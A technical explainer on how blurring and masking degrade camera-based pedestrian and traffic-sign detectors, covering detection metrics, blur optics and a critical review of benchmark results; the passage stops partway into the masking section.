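# How cropping, masking and blurring affect pedestrian and traffic-sign detectors

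## What a camera-based detector does and how a corruption test is scored

An object detector is a neural network that takes an image and returns a list of rectangles, each with a class label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems run detectors on camera frames to find people in the road and read traffic signs. The frames are often imperfect because the lens is dirty or out of focus, a parked van hides half a person, or the image border cuts through a person at the edge. To measure the effect, researchers blur good images, cover part of them (masking) or cut part of them away (cropping), and count what the detector then misses. They add the degradation themselves because widely used driving datasets such as KITTI and Waymo offer no control over its kind and strength. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a set of road footage with graded artificial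 damage, is one attempt to provide that control.

### From pixels to boxes

A detector usually resizes a frame before processing it, and the amount of resizing depends on the detector. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026), a robustness test of person detectors for drone searches, gave three detectors identical 640-pixel frames. YOLOv11 and RT-DETR enlarged them to 1,024 pixels, and Faster R-CNN enlarged them to 800. A person 64 pixels tall in the original frame therefore became about 102 pixels tall in YOLOv11 and RT-DETR, and 80 in Faster R-CNN.

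The resized frame then enters the backbone, a network usually already trained to classify photographs. The backbone turns pixels into feature maps, coarse grids in which each cell holds numbers that summarise the surrounding patch of image. Smaller output layers, called heads, predict bounding boxes from these maps. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2022) built a plain pedestrian detector for the experiments in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*. One of its heads marks where a pedestrian's centre probably lies, another estimates the pedestrian's height and a third fine-tunes the position.

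The detector's raw output contains far too many boxes, with several around the same person. A confidence threshold discards every box whose score is too low. Feifel and colleagues set it at 0.01, which keeps nearly every box and is suitable for drawing performance curves. A working system needs a higher threshold, and *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* (2026) uses 0.7 as its reference value. Non-maximum suppression removes duplicates. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the highest-scoring box that remains. When two people stand close together, this step can delete the correct box for the person behind.

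Detectors fall roughly into two types. A one-stage detector, such as those in the YOLO family, predicts boxes and classes from the feature maps in a single pass. A two-stage detector, such as Faster R-CNN, first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies each region and adjusts its box.

### Finding a person, and finding and reading a sign

A pedestrian detector looks for one class of object, but pedestrians vary in shape as they bend, carry bags and push prams. A traffic sign is rigid and has a standard design, but it is small in the image, and the vehicle's system must identify its meaning as well as find it, for example to distinguish a speed limit of 30 from one of 80.

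Some sign systems find and classify signs in separate modules. The pipeline in *DARTS* (2018), for instance, looks for circles in the frame, cuts out each circular patch, resizes it and passes it to a classifier, which picks the most probable sign. If the classifier's confidence is low, the system discards the patch as a false detection. A sign can therefore be lost at either stage, or kept but misclassified. If a system finds 80% of the signs and classifies 90% of those correctly, it gets 72% of all the signs right.

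Much of the evidence on the robustness of traffic-sign systems covers only the classification of signs that have already been located. *CURE-TSR* (2017) tests this task and reports that even the mildest level of codec error (faults from video encoding) cuts accuracy by at least 30% for every method it tried. *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (2019) tests whether systems can find signs in the full frame, and reports that a dirty lens can halve overall performance. Because the two papers measure different tasks, a system can score well on cropped signs even if its detector would miss most of them in the full frame.

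### Corruptions, severity and adversarial patterns

A corruption is a change to an image, such as blur, noise, a grey rectangle or a crop, made without knowledge of the detector. An adversarial pattern is optimised against a particular detector or a stand-in for it. Adversarial patterns can be plainly visible, although *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) contrasts perceptible distortions with adversarial changes too small for people to notice. A printed sticker is adversarial if its colours were optimised against a detector, whereas a black sticker of the same size is just a mask. Corruption tests show how a detector handles ordinary damage, while adversarial tests show how badly it can fail when someone is trying to fool it. The driving benchmark in *RESBev* (2026) follows this distinction, with fog, snow, darkness and camera failure in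 one category and computed attacks in another.

Severity is the strength of a corruption. It can be a physical quantity, such as the width of the blur in pixels or the share of a person that is hidden, or a level from 1 to 5. The levels come from image-classification benchmarks. Michaelis and colleagues applied them to detection, with 15 corruptions in four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts).

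The levels are not a common scale. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each level changes the pixels, using the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which falls as the image departs from the original. Fog at level 1 scored 13.9 decibels and JPEG compression at level 5 scored 24.4, so by this measure the mildest fog alters an image far more than the harshest compression. For colour saturation, level 3 was milder than level 2. Two software packages also use different strengths for their five levels of "Gaussian blur".

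The amount of pixel change also does not predict how much a detector's performance will drop. Michaelis and colleagues found that fog and brightness shift the whole image but leave local structure intact, whereas impulse noise changes few pixels but harms detection drastically. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's tests, synthetic smoke and dust left almost equal contrast in the image, but YOLOv11 still found 39% of people through the smoke and 6% through the dust. "Severity 3" therefore conveys very little without the blur width or hidden share.

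### Counting hits and misses

Scoring begins with a decision about whether a predicted box $A$ counts as having found an annotated object with box $B$. The usual criterion is intersection over union:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If a pedestrian's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector predicts a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000. Their IoU is 0.6, which counts as a hit under the common requirement of 0.5. If the predicted box is 15 pixels off, the IoU drops to 0.45, and the prediction is scored as both a missed pedestrian and a false alarm.

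Each annotated object can match only one box; any further box on the same object is a false positive. With TP for the matched objects, FP for the boxes that match nothing and FN for the objects that no box matches,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad \text{miss rate}=\frac{FN}{TP+FN}=1-\text{recall}.$$

All three change with the confidence threshold. A lower threshold lets more boxes through, so recall rises, or at least does not fall, and precision usually suffers. Average precision (AP) deals with this by sweeping the threshold across its whole range and taking the area under the resulting curve of precision against recall. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, write it as a sum over thresholds $n$:

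$$AP=\sum_n (R_n-R_{n-1})\,P_n$$

where $R_n$ and $P_n$ are recall and precision at the $n$-th threshold. Many implementations first smooth the curve by replacing each precision value with the highest one found at equal or greater recall.

An example from *Beyond mAP* (2022) shows how AP depends on the rank of a wrong box. A detector returns ten boxes for ten objects, and one box is wrong. If the wrong box has the lowest score, precision stays at 1 until recall reaches 0.9, and AP is 0.9. If it has the highest score, precision never gets above 0.9, and AP is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even though the detector finds the same nine objects.

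AP also depends on the overlap required. AP50 requires an IoU of at least 0.5. The COCO version averages ten APs, at IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020, *One Metric to Measure them All*). If the detector still finds every pedestrian in a blurred image but draws less accurate boxes, the blur will lower the COCO-style AP but may not change AP50.

Pedestrian research prefers the log-average miss rate (LAMR). It fixes nine tolerated rates of false positives per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1, and takes the geometric mean of the miss rates there:

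$$\mathrm{LAMR}=\exp\left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{f}\ln \mathrm{MR}(c_f)\right)$$

Here $c_f$ is the confidence threshold at which the detector comes as close as it can to $f$ false positives per image without exceeding it. A lower LAMR is better. The ten published detectors that Feifel and colleagues list score between 8.7% and 11.0% on the standard subset of the CityPersons pedestrian dataset. This subset leaves out small and heavily hidden people. Because LAMR is a geometric mean, halving the miss rate at one of the nine points lowers it by about 7%, whether the miss rate there goes from 40% to 20% or from 4% to 2%.

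### Scoring a whole corruption test

A full benchmark run yields one score per corruption and severity, 75 in all for 15 corruptions at five levels. Michaelis and colleagues condense them into two numbers. Mean performance under corruption is the plain average,

$$\mathrm{mPC}=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{c=1}^{N_c}\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{s=1}^{N_s}P_{c,s}$$

with $P_{c,s}$ the performance (here AP) under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, $N_c$ the number of corruptions and $N_s$ the number of severities. Relative performance under corruption divides this by the performance on clean images, the most common reference condition:

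$$\mathrm{rPC}=\frac{\mathrm{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

On Cityscapes-C, a corrupted copy of a street-scene dataset, a Faster R-CNN that reached an AP of 36.4 on clean images averaged 12.2 on corrupted ones, for an rPC of 12.2 / 36.4 = 0.335, or about one third. The AP here is the strict COCO-style average, so the loss includes looser boxes and badly ranked false alarms as well as missed objects, and does not mean that the detector missed two thirds of the pedestrians.

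mPC and rPC can rank detectors differently. Suppose detector A scores 50 on clean images and 25 on corrupted ones, and detector B scores 30 and 18. A has the higher mPC (25 against 18), but B has the higher rPC (60% against 50%) because its clean score is lower. Michaelis and colleagues found such a case in practice. Faster R-CNN trained on Cityscapes images repainted in the textures of artworks had an mPC of 14.7 and an rPC of 51.5%, while training on both the repainted and the normal images gave 17.2 and 47.4%. They rank detectors by mPC, which seems the right choice for a vehicle, since road users gain nothing from a detector that is consistent because it is mediocre on clear days. rPC is still useful for telling whether a high mPC comes from resistance to corruption or from a better detector overall.

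Both numbers weigh all corruptions equally, so they can hide a complete failure on one of them. A detector with an AP of 30 on fourteen corruptions and 0 on the fifteenth has an mPC of 28, the same as a detector with an AP of 28 on all fifteen. If their clean scores are also equal, so are their rPCs, even though the first detector fails completely under one corruption, such as motion blur. *AegisBench* reports a real example. On one of its two datasets, rain reduced the three detectors' recall by at most 11%, while the strongest loss of light reduced it to zero. On 300 real drone images taken at night, they found 2 of 759 people. This is a small preprint about aerial images, and its figures won't carry over to roads, but it includes a drop to zero that only separate results for each corruption could reveal, not an average over all nine.

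### What happens at the threshold

AP depends on the order of the confidence scores, not their size. Suppose a detector finds all ten pedestrians in a set of images with scores near 0.8 and no false alarms, and blurring the images lowers every score to about 0.4 without changing the order. AP stays at 1, but if the vehicle only accepts detections that score above 0.5, recall falls from 1 to 0.

The effect also appears under real shifts, though less cleanly. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, a preprint on work still in progress, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) used clear daytime images to choose a threshold at which a YOLOv8 detector would miss no more than 20% of objects. At night, the detector missed 28% to 36% at the same threshold. New thresholds brought the miss rate back to 20% but produced between 43 and 117 false alarms per image, too many for any vehicle to use. For pedestrians,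 *Image Quality Dependent Degradation for AI Systems* reports that recall falls with image quality when the threshold is fixed at 0.7. In one comparison, lowering the threshold for poor images raised recall per frame from 0.428 to 0.474 but somewhat reduced precision.

A test can measure this by setting the threshold on clean images and keeping it fixed, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani did. They also reported AP, which helps explain a drop in recall. If recall collapses but AP doesn't, the detector is still finding the objects but scoring them too low, and a lower threshold might recover them. On their darkest images AP was also zero, so changing the threshold would not have helped.

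LAMR is closer to practice than AP because it ties the miss rate to a rate of false alarms, but like AP it averages over multiple thresholds (nine for LAMR), while a vehicle uses only one. Feifel and colleagues looked at the threshold where each of their 44 trained detectors missed the fewest nearby, unobstructed pedestrians (those within about 22 metres, the braking distance they calculated for 30 km/h). The detector with the fewest stray false alarms at that threshold, 0.48 per image, used the backbone with the worst average LAMR of the four tested. Training runs with the same backbone varied a good deal, so this result is only weak evidence in favour of that backbone, but it is a stronger reason to be cautious about choosing detectors by LAMR.

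Every measure so far also counts a pedestrian stepping into the vehicle's path the same as one walking away from it. Ceccarelli and Montecchi instead weighted objects by distance and collision course when they compared nine detectors that locate objects in three dimensions. In several settings, the detector with the best usual score was not the preferable one under this weighting.

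## What blurring removes and how much detection it costs

Blurring removes fine detail but leaves every object in place. It is the easiest of the three manipulations to describe exactly, because a short formula gives the contrast that remains at each level of detail. Its effect on detection is much harder to determine. In one test, blurring made a traffic-sign system miss most of the signs it had previously detected, while in a driving study it reduced average precision by less than 2%. The difference seems to come mostly from the detectors' training data, though the published experiments don't quite establish this.

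### Blur as a weighted average

A blurred pixel is a weighted average of the sharp pixels around it. The grid of weights is the kernel, and applying the same kernel at every position is a convolution:

$$I'(x,y)=\sum_{u,v}K(u,v)\,I(x-u,\,y-v),\qquad \sum_{u,v}K(u,v)=1$$

Here $I$ is the sharp image, $I'$ is the blurred image and $K$ is the kernel. Because the kernel's weights add up to 1, blurring spreads light between neighbouring pixels without changing the image's overall brightness. The kinds of blur differ in the shape of the kernel.

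Gaussian blur uses a bell-shaped kernel, the product of one bell curve across the image and one down it:

$$G_\sigma(x,y)=g_\sigma(x)\,g_\sigma(y),\qquad g_\sigma(u)=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{u^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The parameter σ gives the width of the bell in pixels. The weight falls to 61% of its peak at a distance of σ from the centre and to about 1% at 3σ, so programs usually cut the kernel off near there. For example, *SS-SFR* (Jakab, Braun and colleagues, 2024) used square kernels 6σ + 1 pixels wide, or 7, 13 and 19 pixels for σ = 1, 2 and 3.

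An out-of-focus lens spreads each point of light into a disc, or into a polygon if the aperture has straight blades. For a disc of radius $r$, the defocus kernel is $1/(\pi r^2)$ inside the disc and zero outside. Many tests simulate defocus with Gaussian blur instead because it is simpler, though Jakab and colleagues concede that this model is simplistic.

Motion blur occurs when the camera or the object moves while the shutter is open, which spreads each point into a line. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests networks that process road images together with text. It simulates motion blur with a horizontal line of $k$ pixels, each with weight $1/k$, where $k$ is picked at random between 15 and 34. On a real vehicle, the length of the line depends partly on speed and exposure time.

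### How much contrast is left

An image can be treated as a sum of stripe patterns, some coarse and some fine. The frequency $f$ of a pattern is the number of light-dark cycles per pixel, so stripes that repeat every 10 pixels have a frequency of 0.1. The finest pattern that a pixel grid can hold alternates between one light and one dark pixel and has a frequency of 0.5. Convolution with a symmetric kernel keeps the spacing of the stripes and multiplies their contrast by a factor that depends on $f$. For a Gaussian, with $g_\sigma$ as its profile along one axis, the factor is

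$$M(f)=\int g_\sigma(u)\cos(2\pi f u)\,du=e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2}$$

MTF50 is the frequency at which half the contrast remains. Setting $M(f)=\tfrac12$ and taking logarithms gives $2\pi^2\sigma^2f^2=\ln 2$, and therefore

$$f_{50}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln 2}{2\pi^2}}\approx\frac{0.187}{\sigma}\ \text{cycles per pixel}$$

Doubling σ halves the MTF50. The loss at any one frequency is far less even, as these values from the formula show:

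| σ (pixels) | MTF50 (cycles per pixel) | Contrast left, 20-pixel cycle | Contrast left, 10-pixel cycle | Contrast left, 5-pixel cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.187 | 95% | 82% | 45% |
| 2 | 0.094 | 82% | 45% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.062 | 64% | 17% | 0.1% |

Going from σ = 1 to σ = 2 barely touches the coarse pattern but nearly wipes out the fine one.

A defocus disc of radius $r$ halves contrast at about $0.35/r$ cycles per pixel and first removes it completely at $0.61/r$. Just above that frequency the contrast factor is negative, so light stripes appear where the dark ones were. Motion blur along a line of $k$ pixels halves the contrast of stripes perpendicular to the motion at about $0.60/k$ and first removes it completely at $1/k$. Stripes parallel to the motion keep all their contrast. At $k$ = 15, the shortest line in the vision-language test, horizontal motion blur halves the contrast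 of vertical stripes at 0.04 cycles per pixel. A Gaussian would need a σ of about 4.7 to do the same.

The Gaussian factor never reaches zero, so a network could in principle learn to read the faint contrast that remains in a noise-free image, unless rounding to 256 brightness levels erases it. In a camera image, sensor noise hides the contrast before it becomes faint enough for rounding to erase.

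### Digits first, then limbs, then the outline

The table gives a rough order in which the parts of an object disappear as blur increases. On a speed-limit sign 30 pixels across, the digit strokes are perhaps 2 pixels wide with slightly wider gaps, so one cycle takes about 5 pixels. The strokes keep 45% of their contrast at σ = 1 but only 4% at σ = 2, which makes a 30 hard to tell from an 80. A bold pictogram with a 10-pixel cycle keeps 45% at σ = 2. The whole sign is a light disc on a darker background and spans half of a 60-pixel cycle, so it keeps 95% of its contrast even at σ = 3. A system may therefore still find a round sign that it can no longer read.

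If a pedestrian is 100 pixels tall, with legs 10 pixels wide and a 10-pixel gap between them, one cycle of leg and gap is 20 pixels. The legs keep 82% of their contrast at σ = 2 and 64% at σ = 3, while the outline of the body, about 40 pixels wide, loses almost none. If the same person is only 25 pixels tall, the cycle shrinks to 5 pixels, and the 5-pixel column shows that the legs almost disappear at σ = 2. The effect of a given σ therefore depends heavily on the size of the object.

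Motion blur removes cues in a different order. A horizontal smear 15 pixels long leaves a leg 10 pixels wide with at most two thirds of its contrast (10/15), and a 30-pixel smear leaves at most one third. The top of the head and the shoulder line stay fairly sharp because they run along the direction of motion. Most of a standing person's edges are vertical, so a horizontal smear is probably close to the worst case.

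These are estimates of what the image loses, and a detector may never have used some of it. They do explain why simple image statistics are such poor predictors of lost performance. *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), a test of systems that build a map of the surroundings as seen from above, compared histograms of pixel values before and after each corruption. Motion blur hardly changed the histogram, yet performance dropped significantly. This is expected, because blur moves light between neighbouring pixels, so the image keeps about the same mixture of dark and bright pixels but in a less useful arrangement.

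### Cityscapes-C: corruptions that the detector has never seen

The results for particular detectors in the 2019 benchmark by Michaelis and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest, but the benchmark's design is still in use. Its 15 corruptions include defocus, motion, zoom and frosted-glass blur. Gaussian blur belongs to a separate set of four corruptions that developers may use for validation. Developers may not train on any of the corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a detector works on types of damage it was not trained on.

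Michaelis and colleagues corrupted three datasets and tested Faster R-CNN with the same backbone on each. The detector kept 60% of its clean score on PASCAL VOC, a set of fairly simple photographs (from 80.5 to 48.6), 50% on COCO, which is larger and more varied (from 36.3 to 18.2), and 33% on the street scenes of Cityscapes. The difference between PASCAL and COCO is hard to interpret because the PASCAL result uses the lenient AP50 and the other two use the stricter COCO-style AP. The difference between COCO and Cityscapes is more informative because the measure is the same and the clean scores are almost equal. To explain it, Michaelis and colleagues point to the many small objects in street scenes.

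These averages cover noise, weather and digital artefacts as well as blur, so the fall from 36.4 to 12.2 on Cityscapes does not measure the effect of blur alone.

The clearest finding about blur itself concerns the backbone. On COCO, the authors gave Faster R-CNN four backbones of increasing strength:

| Backbone | Clean AP | Mean AP under corruption | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 |
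| ResNet-101 | 38.5 | 20.9 | 17.6 |
| ResNeXt-101-32x4d | 40.1 | 22.3 | 17.8 |
| ResNeXt-101-64x4d | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 |

Corruption lowered detection scores by about 18 points whichever backbone the detector had, so a better backbone kept its lead. Taken separately, each type of corruption except blur also lowered scores by about the same amount for every backbone. A five-point lead on sharp images therefore may not remain a five-point lead on blurred ones. One possible reason is that a strong backbone gets part of its advantage from fine detail, which blur removes.

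Improving the output layers helped even less. Cascade R-CNN, which refines its boxes in several stages, raised the clean score on COCO to 40.4 with the smallest backbone but kept only 50% of that score under corruption. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that better output layers can't recover information that the backbone didn't encode. This result covers all 15 corruptions together, but the reasoning applies particularly well to blur.

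### CURE-TSD: lens blur and Gaussian blur on traffic signs

The most detailed figures for signs come from CURE-TSD-Real, the video dataset in *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*. Its makers applied 12 conditions at five levels of severity to 49 clips of Belgian roads, each 300 frames long, producing 2,940 altered clips. They set the levels by eye. Level 1 has no visible effect on the signs, and at level 5 a person can hardly see small and distant ones.

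This dataset treats lens blur and Gaussian blur as separate conditions. The lens blur imitates a six-sided aperture with radius settings of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the Gaussian blur has "blurriness" settings from 5 to 25. Both are controls in the video-editing program Adobe After Effects. If the lens radius is in pixels, treating the aperture as a disc makes the lens blur roughly equivalent to a Gaussian with σ of about 1 at the mildest setting and about 5 at the strongest. The strongest blur disc would then be 20 pixels wide, twice the width of the smallest signs in the dataset.

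The test used the two best algorithms from a 2017 competition. Both find the signs with one network and identify them with another. A detection counts if its IoU is at least 0.5.

| | Algorithm 1, precision | Algorithm 1, recall | Algorithm 2, precision | Algorithm 2, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered video | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Lens blur | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.08 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.08 |

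Averaged over both algorithms, the published losses are 12% of precision and 45% of recall for lens blur, and 18% of precision and 70% of recall for Gaussian blur. The 12% figure looks like a mistake, because the two precisions under lens blur, 0.19 and 0.54, average about 0.37, which is 27% below the clean average of 0.50. The recall losses agree with the algorithms' separate scores.

The averages also describe neither algorithm well. Algorithm 1 lost 89% of its recall under Gaussian blur. Algorithm 2 lost none, but it had found only 7% of the signs in the unaltered video, presumably the easiest ones. Its recall rose from 0.07 to 0.08, which is probably too small a change to need an explanation. The authors suggest that blur may have caused the improvement by removing some false detections, but that doesn't fit the table, where the algorithm's precision fell.

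The results also don't prove that a Gaussian kernel is more harmful than a disc, because the two sets of levels use unrelated settings and the Gaussian ones may simply have been stronger. Gaussian blur was about as damaging as the average condition in the dataset, which reduced recall by 68%. Shadow reduced it by 21% and video-encoding errors by 93%.

In the same test, the authors also removed colour while leaving the edges mostly intact. Algorithm 1 then found no signs, while Algorithm 2 lost no more than 10% on any measure. They infer that Algorithm 1 depends heavily on colour. But Algorithm 1 also lost most of its recall under blur, which leaves the colour of a large sign nearly unchanged, so colour alone was evidently not enough.

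The companion paper *Challenging Environments for Traffic Sign Detection* (Temel, Alshawi and colleagues, 2019) covers a larger version of the dataset, which adds 49 simulated drives to the real ones. It reports that severe conditions lowered precision by 0.17 and recall by 0.28 on average. These are absolute drops over all 12 conditions, so they can't be compared directly with the percentages for blur.

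The algorithms date from 2017 and performed poorly even on clean video, so the exact losses are an unreliable guide to current systems. Still, the results show that having blurred examples available for training does not guarantee that a system will handle blur. The training material included clips with blur and the other corruptions at all levels. Algorithm 1 came out of a competition built on this material and had a stage for recognising the type of corruption, yet it still lost most of its recall.

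### Virtual KITTI: half the sharpness for almost no loss

Jakab and colleagues got a very different result with Virtual KITTI, a computer-generated copy of real driving scenes. They applied Gaussian blur to its 2,126 images at σ = 1, 2 and 3 and measured the sharpness of the edges in each version. They then compared three detectors with the same type of backbone: Faster R-CNN, YOLOF (a one-stage detector) and DETR (a transformer, which weighs all parts of the image against one another).

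In the table below, the "expected" column combines the filter's blur with the softness the images already had. Contrast factors multiply, so if both are roughly Gaussian, the values of $1/f_{50}^2$ add. The other columns are the paper's measurements.

| σ | MTF50 expected | MTF50 measured | Faster R-CNN, AP | YOLOF, AP | DETR, AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.245 | 69.45 | 60.06 | 61.91 |
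| 1 | 0.149 | 0.160 | 69.05 | 59.82 | 62.28 |
| 2 | 0.088 | 0.120 | 69.06 | 59.70 | 61.15 |
| 3 | 0.061 | 0.119 | 69.17 | 59.20 | 61.10 |

Blurring halved measured sharpness but barely changed AP. From sharp images to σ = 3, the three detectors lost 0.28, 0.86 and 0.81 points of AP. The paper reports changes of 0.58%, 1.45% and 1.93%, but these are the gaps between each detector's best and worst scores, and DETR's best score was not on the sharp images.

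The results very likely stayed stable mainly because of how the detector was trained. The authors divided the images into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, used the same division for all four versions of the dataset, and credit the stable results to "models trained on degraded images". So the detector tested at σ = 3 had apparently also been trained on images blurred at σ = 3, which the rules of Cityscapes-C forbid. The Virtual KITTI study shows that blurred images of these scenes mostly still contain enough information to find the objects, but it does not show whether a detector trained on sharp images can use that information.

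The test setup also strongly favoured the detectors. Each had to learn only one type and strength of blur, while the sign algorithms were tested under 12 conditions at five levels. Rendered images have no sensor noise unless someone adds it, so the detectors could learn to use the faint contrast that Gaussian blur leaves behind. The frames come from a few simulated drives, and the paper does not say whether similar neighbouring frames were split between the training and test sets. If they were, the detectors had trained on near-copies of the test images.

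The sharpness measurements also don't match the stated blur. A Gaussian with σ = 2 has an MTF50 of 0.094, and the blurred image can't exceed that unless something has also sharpened it, but the measured value is 0.120. At σ = 3, the reported value is about twice what it should be. The kernel size doesn't explain this, because 19 pixels hold more than 99% of the weight along each axis at σ = 3. Resizing can't have hidden the blur either, because the detectors' default settings enlarge the images from 1,242 to 1,333 pixels wide, which makes the blur about 7% wider.

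The way the software selects edges may be at fault. It searches every version of the dataset for slanted edges that are clean enough to measure. At σ = 3 an edge spreads over many pixels, so the software may have rejected the softest edges or cut off their tails, and either would raise the average. This is a guess, because the authors note how little the last two values differ but don't explain it. They compare their result with a published figure of 0.117 for a blur of radius 2. The strongest filter may also have been weaker than its label. Either way, the fall in MTF50 from 0.245 to 0.119 is not a reliable guide to how much blur the detectors tolerated.

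The overall AP also obscures differences between object sizes. For medium-sized objects (32 to 96 pixels square), AP fell from the sharp version to σ = 3 for all three detectors, by 1.2 points for Faster R-CNN, 1.9 for YOLOF and 2.4 for DETR. The scores for small objects are erratic. Faster R-CNN rose from 51.3 to 56.1 at σ = 3, and YOLOF from 26.2 to 33.0 at σ = 2. Blur is unlikely to make small objects that much easier to find, so these scores probably include several points of chance variation, more than the whole effect the study reports. The study gives no separate result for pedestrians.

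Jakab and colleagues suggest that an out-of-focus camera may not significantly affect object detection in autonomous driving. Their experiment supports this only when the training images have the same strength of blur as the camera. If a lens drifts out of focus after the detector has been trained, Cityscapes-C is the closer comparison. Jakab and colleagues could have tested that case without further training by running the detectors trained on sharp images on the three blurred test sets. This would have separated the effect of training from the effect of lost detail.

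### Tests of current detectors

Newer detectors still lose accuracy under blur. *OD-VIRAT* (2025), a benchmark of surveillance footage, tested several detectors under motion blur at five severities. At the highest severity, motion blur alone cut the scores of RetinaNet (an older one-stage detector) and Deformable-DETR (a transformer) to about a third of their clean values.

In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) ran YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and the transformer RT-DETR on COCO images with a mixture of the corruptions from the 2019 benchmark. All four detectors got steadily worse as severity rose, and their curves had a similar shape. The researchers kept every box with a confidence score above 0.001, so a vehicle with a stricter threshold could lose more.

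A comparison of YOLO versions for robots supports the idea that training data and scene matter more than the choice of detector. In *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026), models trained on COCO performed poorly under strong blur, while models trained on a simpler set of images of tools did well on blurred pictures. The paper's explanation is that the structure and colours of the tools survived the blur. The uncluttered scenes also helped. Because the COCO and tool models differ in both their training and their test images, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two. It does show that testing on large, distinct objects can easily make blur look harmless.

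The most detailed recent study, *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026), tested six families of open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a text prompt names without needing a fixed list of classes. It tested them under motion blur, simulated air turbulence and pixelation. Under motion blur, larger models kept a larger share of their score on clean images. The correlation between model size and share kept was 0.77 on COCO and 0.70 on LVIS, which uses the same images with many more object categories. The amount of training data correlated less strongly with the share kept, at 0.42 on COCO and 0.22 on LVIS.

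Pathak and colleagues trace most of the difference to the backbone. Under motion blur and turbulence, the older convolutional backbones (ResNet) did worst, small transformers did better, and the two largest transformers did best, performing similarly to each other. This is consistent with the blur exception in the 2019 benchmark, because a large model can keep a bigger share of its score and still lose some of its lead. Pathak and colleagues measured that share, while Michaelis and colleagues tested whether a backbone loses a fixed number of points.

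The published tables give exact scores for pixelation, which also removes fine detail. Pixelation at severity $s$ shrinks an image by a factor of $2^s$ and enlarges it again. At severity 3 the factor is 8, which removes every pattern with a cycle shorter than 16 pixels. A Gaussian blur with σ = 3 halves the contrast of patterns with a 16-pixel cycle, so the two are loosely comparable, although pixelation cuts off more abruptly. Scores began to fall at about this severity. Detectors without special training can therefore tolerate a fair amount of lost detail in ordinary photographs, many of which show large objects.

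The drop in score varies widely between models. In the pixelation results for COCO, a large version of YOLO-World, which has a convolutional backbone, fell from 45.4 to 10.1, keeping 22% of its clean score. GLIP-T, which has a small transformer backbone, fell from 46.6 to 26.2 and kept 56%. The largest version of GLEE fell from 61.7 to 51.8 and kept 84%, while the smallest, trained in the same way but with a ResNet backbone, kept 50%. The GLEE comparison is the fairest because the rest of the system is nearly the same, though the two backbones differ in both size and type.

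Pathak and colleagues also found that pixelation greatly changed the responses of the backbone's early layers, while the later layers' responses to clean and pixelated images overlapped more. Early layers mostly react to edges and fine texture, so one would expect a loss of detail to show there first. Adding a remark about low resolution to the text prompt made almost no difference.

These tests used surveillance footage, everyday photographs and pictures of tools. Pathak and colleagues included road images, some from the driving dataset BDD-100K, but used them to study real weather, not blur of a known width. Estimates of how much blur at a given σ reduces a current detector's performance on pedestrians and signs on the road are therefore still extrapolated from other kinds of images.

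## Masking part of a pedestrian or a sign

Masking replaces some pixels of an image and leaves the others untouched. Unlike blur, it removes coarse and fine detail alike, but only in one place. Researchers use it to imitate occlusion, for example by a parked car in front of a pedestrian or a branch in front of a sign. For each pixel,

$$x' = (1-M)\cdot x + M\cdot c$$

Here $x$ is the original value, $x'$ is the new one, $M$ is the mask (1 at hidden pixels, 0 elsewhere) and $c$ is the fill value. The fill can be a constant such as black, or it can vary from pixel to pixel, as with noise, a blurred copy of the image or a photograph of a brick wall. Values of $M$ between 0 and 1 make the mask translucent.

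Designers of masking tests have to decide how much of the pedestrian or sign to hide, which part to hide and what to put in its place. They usually measure severity by the share hidden, but two masks of the same size can have very different effects.

### A black box is also an object

Suppose a pedestrian wears a coat with a brightness of 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A black rectangle over part of the coat hides the folds and the arms, and adds straight edges where the brightness jumps by 0.4. A grey rectangle with a brightness of 0.5 hides just as much, but the brightness changes by only 0.1 at its edges.

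The network has no input value that stands for "unknown". Many networks first subtract the average colour of their training images, so that colour enters as 0 and black as a negative number (about −2.1 in the red channel with the usual settings for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs). Others, including many YOLO versions, skip this step, so black enters as 0. Either way, the network processes the masked rectangle like any other part of the scene.

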